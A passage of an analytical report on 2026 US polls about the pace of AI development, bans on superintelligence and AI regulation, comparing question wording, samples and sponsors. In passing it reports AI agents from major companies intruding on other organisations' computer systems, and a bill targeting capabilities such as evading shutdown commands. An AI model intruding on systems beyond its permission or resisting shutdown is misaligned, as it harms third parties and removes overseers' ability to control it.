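Press accounts are even harder to turn into percentages, because reporters choose whom to speak to and have good reason to quote the most alarming people. In September 2026, Axios quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that losing control of AI was "entirely possible if we do not act". *Who Can Say No?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.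 These are important people, but each speaks only for himself, and a chief executive's call for an industry-wide slowdown may partly serve his company's interests.

In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it was safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. "Many" could mean fifty people or several thousand, and they might disagree about whether to keep a model private, delay its release or end its training. An anonymous survey of a random sample of each company's staff, with separate questions on each policy, would tell us much more about staff views than further signatures or interviews.

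## What Americans say about the pace of AI development in 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. It is much less clear how many want development to stop altogether, since 12% chose that answer in one September poll and 30% in another about a week later. In all five polls, hardly anyone wanted AI to move faster.

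### Five polls, five questions

| Pollster and dates | Sample (margin of error) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters (±3) | The use of AI in the US | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults (±2.5) | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
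| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults (±3.5) | What US companies should do about developing powerful AI systems | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults (±2.9) | The development of AI technology in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters (±3.4) | The advance of AI in general | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

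The poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, is probably the best guide to what all adults think. It interviewed members of a probability panel by phone and online (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fox News picked its respondents at random from a national voter file, which is also a sound method but leaves out people who aren't registered to vote. The Economist/YouGov poll (2026) also covered only registered voters, and YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel.

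The questions also had different subjects. Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, so a voter who thought schools were adopting chatbots too hastily could answer "too quickly" without having a view on how fast companies should build new models. Personal harm doesn't seem to have been the main reason for that answer. In the same poll, 20% of voters said AI had harmed them, 26% said it had helped them and 53% said it had made little difference (Fox News, 2026). At least 39% of voters therefore said AI use was moving too quickly without reporting that it had harmed them.

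Only CBS News and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about the pace. The other three pollsters asked people to judge it, and those who think AI is moving too fast may still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because they fear that China would overtake them. Others may want something more specific than a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose greatest concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law requiring human drivers would help him more than delaying the next chatbot would.

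### "Stop" in two September polls

CBS News finished interviewing on 18 September, and Quinnipiac started on 24 September. Both polls gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. The two polls' results were close for "slow down" and "speed up" but far apart for "stop" and "keep the current pace".

| Companies should... | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
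| Stop | 12% | 30% | +18 |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% | +4 |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% | -23 |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% | -2 |

The combined margin of error is about 4.3 points, so chance can't explain an 18-point difference on stopping. Public opinion also rarely moves that far in a week, so the most likely explanation is the wording of the questions.

Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing down both ended with "until their safety can be evaluated". The option to stop therefore described a nominally temporary halt rather than a permanent ban. The phrase also implies that nobody has properly evaluated these systems yet, which makes continuing at the current pace sound reckless. In the 2024 survey's experiment, a lack of safeguards sharply reduced support for an AI project, so this implication could easily change many answers.

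Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful" AI systems, while CBS asked about AI research and development as a whole. Stopping the development of powerful systems would mostly affect a few large companies, but stopping all AI research would also end AI work on medical scans and weather forecasts. The word "powerful" may also sound threatening.

Because both changes came at once, the two polls can't show how much each mattered. Differences in how the pollsters found and questioned people may also have contributed a little. A pollster could find out by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample, but neither CBS nor Quinnipiac did.

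Quinnipiac's wording may have moved about 20% of respondents from being happy with the current pace to wanting to slow down, and a similar number from wanting to slow down to wanting to stop. The figures would look the same if it had moved people directly from the current pace to stopping, but the smaller shifts seem more plausible because each person would only have had to change their mind slightly.

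Neither figure measures support for a permanent ban. CBS's 12% probably understates how many people want to halt the most capable systems, because someone who wants that may still want research on medical AI to continue. Quinnipiac's 30% probably overstates support for a lasting halt, because it includes people who would accept development resuming after a few months of tests. Both pollsters also asked what companies should do, and in the 2024 survey that kind of question drew more support than one about a legal ban.

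According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This fairly describes CBS's own poll and roughly fits Quinnipiac's, since slowing down was the most popular answer in both. However, a substantial minority in Quinnipiac's poll preferred to stop, at least for a time.

Some Americans who didn't choose to slow or stop AI development still seem willing to accept a slowdown for the sake of safety. In another question from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Since 77% had chosen stopping or slowing down, at least 9% of adults supported the standards without having chosen either.

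### Support for faster development

Two polls come closest to measuring current public support for encouraging AI. In the CBS poll, 7% wanted companies to speed up, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 5% wanted them to move faster. Similar shares thought AI was moving too slowly: 8% in the AP-NORC poll, 6% in the Fox News poll and 1% in the Economist poll.

More people choose speed when the question gives a reason for it and leaves out the middle option. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if they made mistakes, while 77% wanted them to go slowly and get it right the first time. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a December 2025 poll in which about two in ten voters preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach.

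These two questions forced people who were satisfied with the current pace to choose between speed and caution. In the CBS poll, 44% wanted the current pace or a faster one. If opinion was similar in 2025, only about half of the people with that view chose speed when given just two options. But the cautious options were attractively worded, and someone who likes the current pace could easily think that companies are already being careful.

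Wanting companies to develop AI faster is different from wanting the government to encourage AI. Someone could want frontier companies to slow down and still want the government to give universities larger grants. The share of the public who supported government encouragement in the 2024 survey was several times the share who wanted faster development in 2026, even though respondents in 2024 were asked only about AI with subjective experience.

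In 2023, 38% of researchers preferred faster progress, but the survey reported in November 2026 suggests that fewer do now. They are probably still more likely than the public to want faster progress, but nobody has published 2026 answers from both groups to the same question, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Priorities for the government

AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said this of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

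People could rate every aim as very important, so these answers don't show what they would give up. Few people would say human control of AI is unimportant, but those who think it essential may disagree about how to secure it. One might want more research on controlling AI, another a law requiring that AI systems can be switched off, and a third a halt to the most capable models.

The order of the aims is more informative than any single percentage. If about 80% of adults rated human control highly and about 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% gave high importance to control but not to innovation. Competing with China ranked low, although it is President Donald Trump's main argument against slowing down. Almost half of adults still think it highly important, but more people care about keeping AI under control.

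The answers on innovation also show that the small shares wanting faster development are a poor measure of support for encouraging AI. Only 8% of AP-NORC's respondents thought AI was developing too slowly, but about half wanted the government to give high priority to innovation. So at least about 40% wanted innovation promoted without thinking that AI was developing too slowly. Some of them probably had other technologies in mind, or useful applications of existing AI.

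### Party and age

In all four polls with published results by party, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want slower AI development. Quinnipiac did not publish results by party for its question.

| Share saying too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 68% | 58% | 41% |
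| AP-NORC, September | 76% | not given | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 82% | 74% | 59% |

(AP-NORC counted independents who lean towards a party with that party.)

Most Republicans and most Democrats think AI is moving too fast, though the majority is larger among Democrats. The parties may be on opposite sides about whether companies should slow down or stop, which 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted in the CBS poll. This is a single poll, taken only days after Trump rejected a slowdown. Some Republicans may think AI is moving too fast and still agree with him that America must not hold back.

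Labow reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats in AP-NORC's poll gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. According to Fortune, Republicans placed more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with other countries, and less on the environment. A bill about human control might therefore win votes from both parties more easily than one presented as a way to beat China or limit data centres' electricity use.

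Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Trump's handling of AI had a 67% disapproval rating. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, though this preference may have little effect on how people vote if they care more about prices or wars.

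Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who is president. When Pew asked in 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans were less confident than Democrats. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, under Donald Trump, 36% of voters were confident and 63% were not. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%) and Republican men (55%) were among the few large groups in which most people were confident.

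Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI use was moving too quickly, but Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Young people may be more comfortable using AI but also more worried about their careers. If so, questions about AI use and AI development could produce opposite results.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

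Several events made the pace of AI a national issue shortly before the September and October polls. AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems. Company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace to give government regulation time to catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he also said that the country could have guardrails. Democrats made his refusal a midterm campaign issue, according to a Washington Post article that Hendrix cites.

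Comparing the January poll with the later ones doesn't show whether these events made people more cautious, because the result depends on which later poll is used. Quinnipiac's 77% in September is 18 points higher than Fox News's 59% in January, but CBS's 55%, also in September, is four points lower. Since the two September polls differ by 22 points, the effects of wording could easily hide a real change of five or ten points.

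Polls that asked only whether AI was moving too fast are easier to compare, and pollsters ran several earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February, and YouGov (2026) asked a version of the question in early May, at the end of May and in late July. Some of these polls recorded many people as unsure and others almost none, so the last column below leaves out people who gave no opinion.

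| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 71% | 21% | 1% | 76% |

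The last column shows no steady rise. Pew's figure from February is almost the same as YouGov's from October, so most Americans with an opinion already thought AI was moving too fast months before the arguments of September. The raw figures can be misleading. Between YouGov's two polls in May, the share answering "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks, but the first poll seems to have given people almost no way to say they weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, the share rose slightly.

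YouGov's July and October polls offer the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because their questions appear to be the same. Among respondents with an opinion, the share saying "too quickly" rose from 71% to 76%, a change about as large as chance could produce. Among all respondents, it rose by eight points, but the July sample represented adult citizens and the October sample represented registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely and were less often unsure. Some of the intrusions had also happened before the July poll, so it was not a true baseline.

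The change between those two polls was much larger among Democrats (from 68% to 82%) than among Republicans (from 56% to 59%). This would be expected if the row between Amodei and Trump had made the pace of AI a party issue. The different samples could explain some of the Democrats' 14-point rise, but probably not all of it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

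In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac repeated the question word for word in September, the figure was little changed at 53%. But an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers may have little effect on what people expect in their own daily lives, even if it makes them keener on a slowdown.

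Monthly polls that asked similar samples the same question about pace could show whether opinion changed and roughly when. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether people were reacting to the intrusions, the warnings from company leaders, Trump's refusal or the election campaign, because all of them came within a few months.

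## US polls on banning superintelligence and on how much to regulate

People who think AI is moving too fast may not want to ban any of it. In polls about superintelligence, between 58% and 69% of Americans have opposed building it or backed a ban, though some of them would lift the ban once the technology was shown to be safe. But in a June 2026 poll where pollsters offered likely voters safety rules as an alternative, 66% chose the rules and 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI.

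Support for regulation depends much less on the question asked than support for a ban does. About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation, according to polls by both universities and groups that campaign on AI.

### Polls on superintelligence

The Sentience Institute, which studies what people think about AI, especially AI that might be sentient, asked about a ban in a 2023 supplement to its regular Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the supplement. The institute isn't neutral on the subject, since it urges policymakers to act decisively on the public's concerns in its summary of the results.

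Two later polls come from the Future of Life Institute, which has a stronger interest in the results. The institute works to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", and in 2023 it led an open letter calling for a pause on training AI more powerful than GPT-4. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a poll by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. Its second poll, *AI Principles* (2026), tested statements about how society should control AI.

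In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill to ban superintelligence, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the results. Bryson Gillette ran a new poll later that month, which Mousicos (2026) reported for the technology site Tech.co in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
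|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, May–July 2023 | US adults | Banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% support |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
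| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Only some of these people want a permanent ban. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34% would accept it, but only once scientists find a way to make it safe.

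The 2025 respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI that included both supporters' hopes and critics' fears. It mentioned discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, and AI that could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself, perhaps within weeks or months of reaching the level of human experts. Their answers after this short briefing may differ from what they would have said if simply asked about "superintelligence".

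In a February 2026 poll, respondents were given six pairs of opposing statements to choose between before they were asked about prohibiting superintelligence. In the first pair, 77% preferred human control of AI to giving it more independence, and they may have wanted their later answers to be consistent with that choice. Even so, 24% were unsure about prohibiting superintelligence, compared with 14% for a statement that powerful AI needs a way for people to shut it down promptly. People's views seem to have been less settled on the ban than on the need for a way to shut AI down.

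Bryson Gillette found that 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. That figure doesn't measure support for a ban, because some people oppose a company's project without wanting the government to forbid it, as the 2024 survey of researchers and the public found. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 61% of voters expected humans to keep little or no control over such a system, which helps to explain the opposition.

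The Future of Life Institute's figure of 5% support among adults for the "status quo of fast, unregulated development" in the 2025 poll is too low. It counts only those who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". It leaves out those who were content with development through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Bryson Gillette puts the two groups together at 16% for superhuman AI and 17% for AI that performs as well as human experts, which is still a small minority but about three times the Institute's figure.

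### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The Data for Progress poll is the only one in the table about an actual bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on 3 September 2026. According to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, its two main measures are a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules.

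The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the definition includes any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. AI would only have to match people at many things, not outperform them at nearly everything, and a court might decide that some systems already on sale qualify.

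A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier AI, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies that did so would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and could use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

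Common Dreams reports support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans. The pollster asked about the permanent ban and the temporary pause in one question, so the 68% overall support could include many people who wanted only one. Voters might also react differently to the bill's definition or its prison sentences than to a short summary of its aims.

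Only about 7% of voters gave no opinion, although Sanders and Casar had announced the bill just a week earlier, so most respondents were probably judging the pollster's description rather than a proposal they already knew. Republican support may also have been unusually easy to win then, because President Trump didn't publicly reject a slowdown until mid-September. Support among voters doesn't guarantee votes in Congress, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many members would back the bill.

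### A ban compared with other policies

To find out how a ban compares with other policies, the AI Policy Institute made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the three options:

- **No regulation:** AI systems would face no requirements, and users would be responsible for any illegal activity.
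- **Guardrails:** companies would have to put safety and security measures in their most advanced models. These would have to address extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI that evades human control.
- **Ban:** building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved that it would be safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
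|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Essentially the same ban had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation but 21% when the alternative was guardrails. If the same voters answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI, which seems right for most of these voters. But about one in five voters, including 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, still preferred a ban to guardrails.

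A differently worded question in the same poll can make support for a ban look much larger. When asked to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Assuming again that the same people answered both questions, at least 61% of voters agreed with this statement but did not choose the ban over guardrails. They weren't necessarily being inconsistent, because the ban covered all AI more powerful than today's, including systems far less capable than humans in some respects, and the guardrails were also supposed to keep AI under human control.

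Support for a ban also depends on what it would cover and how long it would last. According to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, also found that Americans preferred regulation to a ban, by 62% to 18%. But when the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% unregulated development. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the ban beat unregulated development by 46 points. The Searchlight Institute asked about banning further AI research, while the AI Policy Institute's ban would have left existing systems alone and ended once stronger ones were proved safe. Many people who would accept a temporary limit on the strongest systems apparently don't want to stop AI research altogether.

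The AI Policy Institute has a stake in how people answer its polls. *New Polling* describes the institute's mission as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI" to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and its sister organisation campaigns for such policies. The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in panels. In 2023, YouGov put a set of the institute's questions to its own respondents and got similar results, which suggests that the recruitment method made little difference. Because YouGov used identical wording, its results don't show whether the wording was fair.

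The institute says most of its policy questions pair each option with the strongest objection to it. Several do, but the three in the table don't. The guardrails option lists dangers that the rules would prevent but doesn't mention costs or delays. In a separate question on testing AI models for national security risks, voters read that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower development. Support for testing was 59%, compared with 78% for guardrails over no regulation. The policies also differ, so the missing objections can't be assumed to explain the whole 19-point gap, but the 78% probably overstates support for guardrails.

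The institute's check on wording has a similar weakness, because its eight questions on government oversight cover several different policies. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and the institute concluded that the majority persists however the question is framed. But one question asks whether safety reviews should be compulsory (65%) or voluntary (22%), and another asks whether the government (62%) or companies (24%) should lead on safety standards. The results are good evidence that voters support many kinds of oversight, but they don't show how wording affects support for any one of them.

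Two questions about local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are a cleaner test of how the alternative affects support for a ban, because both worded the ban identically. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the data centre came with safety requirements and protection for jobs. The fall is less than half as large as for the ban on more powerful AI, perhaps because guardrails on AI do little about a data centre's noise or electricity use.

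None of these pollsters asked AI researchers to choose among the same options. The 2024 survey asked both groups about each policy separately, so part of the gap it found on a ban could come from members of the public who support a ban when asked about it on its own but would choose guardrails if offered both.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

The AIMS survey provides direct evidence of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster says. In 2023, 71% of respondents said they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed when asked if they opposed it, according to the Sentience Institute. These figures add up to 108%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 8% said they both supported and opposed the regulation.

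If each question went to a different random half of the sample, nobody had to contradict themselves. But the total would still be 8 points too high, and only chance or the wording could explain that.

The 8% depends on how the institute calculated agreement. For a later AIMS survey, it used the share of people who had an opinion. If it did the same in 2023, the totals for each statement leave out those who answered "no opinion", who may not be the same people for every statement. If enough people were left out, the overlap could be smaller or even zero.

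Acquiescence, or agreeing with statements regardless of their content, would inflate both totals. If 8% of people agreed with both statements for this reason and everyone else took one consistent side, real support for regulation would be 71 - 8 = 63% and real opposition 37 - 8 = 29%. If another 10% agreed with neither statement, 18% would need to have agreed with both to produce the same totals, so real support would be 53% and real opposition 19%.

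In both versions, supporters outnumber opponents by 34 points, because acquiescence adds the same amount to each side. The public therefore favors regulation either way, although the 71% figure is probably too high. If acquiescence also added 8 to 18 points to support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the real figure would be between 45% and 55% instead of 63%. This is a rough estimate, since people may agree more readily with some statements than with others.

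AIMS respondents supported some very different bans at similar rates. 63% supported banning smarter-than-human AI, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. Support for global bans was 70% for developing sentience in AI, 71% for AI-enhanced humans and 72% for robot-human hybrids, though the survey did not define the last two. The Sentience Institute suggests that a general distrust of advanced AI could explain the similarity, but some of it could also come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

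People who work with AI also sometimes agree with conflicting poll statements. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 52% of those who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. But the most popular approach in that group was slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. The group was probably small, and many in it may not have been researchers, but Bryson Gillette's result is a reason not to assume that acquiescence is a problem only among people who know little about AI.

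### Why AIMS found more support for bans than the 2024 survey

Support for a ban was 63% in AIMS and 31% in the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues. One reason for the gap is that the AIMS question was about AI smarter than humans, which sounds like a threat to everybody, while the 2024 question was about AI with subjective experience, which might be much less capable than a human.

But most AIMS respondents also supported a ban on sentient AI, which is much closer to the subject of the 2024 survey. The regular AIMS surveys found 58% in favour in 2021 and 62% in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found 66% in November and December 2024. The type of system asked about therefore can't explain the whole difference between the results. The later figures on sentient AI don't show whether support for banning smarter-than-human AI has also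 risen.

Part of the gap comes from how the teams counted answers. The 31% is a share of everyone who rated the statement, whereas AIMS leaves out people with no opinion. If the 2024 team had left out those who didn't know, support would have been 33%. Also leaving out those who neither agreed nor disagreed would have raised it to 43%.

The choice of sample matters too. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other commercial panels and to 1,510 from Prolific, the platform that supplied the 2024 survey's American respondents. On Prolific, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, nine points fewer than in the other sample.

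A gap of 14 to 24 points remains between the two surveys after allowing for differences in counting and sampling. Differences between the questions probably explain much of it. The AIMS term "sentient AI" may remind people of films about rebellious machines, whereas the 2024 survey carefully defined subjective experience. The 2024 survey also listed milder policies, so many respondents could express caution without supporting a ban. AIMS offered three degrees of agreement, from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", which may have encouraged people with weak views to agree.

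Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific respondents were more educated and more liberal than the other sample, and more of them had had a conversation with an AI (64% compared with 29%). In these ways they were probably more like AI researchers. If the 2024 survey had used a more typical sample of Americans, it might have found more support for a ban and a wider gap between researchers and the public.

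However, the Prolific sample might have been more accurate. The commercial panels would have exaggerated support for a ban if they contained more people who rushed through the survey agreeing with everything. The team couldn't reliably trace the differences between the samples to demographics or experience with AI, so both explanations remain possible.

### How much regulation Americans want

The best recent evidence of public opinion on AI regulation in general comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveys a probability panel and, unlike the campaign groups, has no obvious stake in AI policy. It asked US citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its topline report gives the results of two surveys in 2026.

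| The government has done... | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | 65% | 68% |
| About the right amount | 26% | 22% |
| Too much | 8% | 8% |

The increase in "too little" answers could easily be due to chance. Of the 1,320 people in the summer survey, 1,241 had also taken the earlier one, and Annenberg found no clear change when it compared each person's answers. Over the same months, however, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%.

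In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. In the earlier survey, 52% of respondents thought the federal government should take the lead, 15% chose the states, and 33% were unsure.

The 8% who told Annenberg that the government has done too much is well below the 21% who told Pew in 2024 that they worried more about the government going too far. At least part of the difference is due to the questions. Pew asked about future regulation and offered no middle answer, while Annenberg asked about what the government had already done. Someone who approves of today's light rules but expects Congress to overreach could answer "about the right amount" to Annenberg and "go too far" to Pew.

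Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar figures from October. In that poll, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator provides polling and messaging advice to progressives, so it has an interest in finding popular policies for Democrats to campaign on. Still, 61% of Republicans in its poll wanted more regulation, close to Annenberg's 58% who thought the government had done too little.

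Most people who like AI also want more regulation. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users, and even 57% of people who said they loved the technology, were in favour. Pew found a similar pattern among AI experts.

Support for regulating AI is much higher than support for any particular regulator. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three groups they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 21% chose AI companies, and 21% chose an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations.

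AI is also becoming a higher priority for voters. The share who named it among the five most important issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. That is about the same as the share for crime or for taxes, but far below the 61% for inflation and the cost of living. A candidate who opposes regulating AI may therefore lose few votes over it.

### Whether the sponsor affects the answer

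A campaign group can influence a poll without making up data, by choosing a question that suits its cause, asking it after questions about dangers, or publicising only the most helpful results. These choices don't seem to matter a great deal in polls on AI regulation, because groups that want strict rules don't consistently find more support than independent pollsters do.

| Poll | Sponsor | Favours regulation | Opposes it |
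|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | University | 68% say the government has done too little | 8% say too much |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | University | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development | 9% oppose them |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Progressive polling group | 66% want more | 12% want less |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Campaigns on AI risk | 73% support slow, heavily regulated development | 12% oppose it |
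| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Campaigns for AI oversight | 78% prefer guardrails | 8% prefer no regulation |

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University, which doesn't campaign on AI. The figures vary partly because the pollsters asked different questions, and it is easier to support safety standards than to say that the government has failed. But no pollster in the table found more than 12% taking the opposite view, so the public's preference for regulation can't be an artefact of campaigners' polls.

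The campaigners' results on bans are harder to check because none of the independent pollsters asked about a law against superintelligence. The closest questions were in the two September polls on what companies should do, where 12% and 30% wanted them to stop developing AI or powerful AI. Both polls also offered slowing down as an option, which would reduce support for stopping even if the pollsters were unbiased. The AI Policy Institute found that 21% preferred a ban to guardrails, which falls between those two results. Campaign groups got the figures above 60% only when they left out regulation as an alternative or combined a ban with other policies or conditions.

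The sponsors' headlines also tend to match their goals. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause, emphasises that most people would not allow superhuman AI today. The AI Policy Institute, which wants public oversight, emphasises that voters prefer guardrails to a ban. Both can be right about the same voters, because someone who wants to keep superhuman AI off the market until it is safe may see guardrails as the best way to do that.

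Two polls differ on how much voters support cooperating with other countries and how far the parties disagree about it. The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, found that 55% of voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it, with Democrats only six points more supportive than Republicans. In May 2026, a Fox News poll made voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and they split 51% to 49%. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while a similar share of Republicans chose independence.

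The share in favour of cooperation was almost the same in both polls, but Fox News found nearly twice as many people against it. The AI Policy Institute let voters say they weren't sure, and 19% did. It also compared shared standards on AI to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which may have made cooperation sound more familiar and less political. In its report, the institute calls partisan differences on AI "negligible", which is consistent with the responses to its questions on off switches and safety tests but not to its question on cooperation.

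## Why the two groups answer differently

Researchers and the American public could disagree about banning or slowing AI for several reasons, which can all be partly true. The samples contain different kinds of people. The groups also expect different risks and benefits, have different things to lose and know different things about AI, and they may picture different laws when they read "ban" or "regulation". The evidence is strongest for differences in expected risk and weakest for the idea that ignorance makes the public cautious, but no survey has tested all these explanations on both groups.

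### The make-up of the samples

Most AI researchers are men, and men are more enthusiastic about AI than women are. Among the AI experts in Pew Research Center (2025), 74% were men and 21% were women. If gender explained the gap between researchers and the public, men in the public would answer much like male researchers. Pew's figures on excitement about AI can be used to test this.

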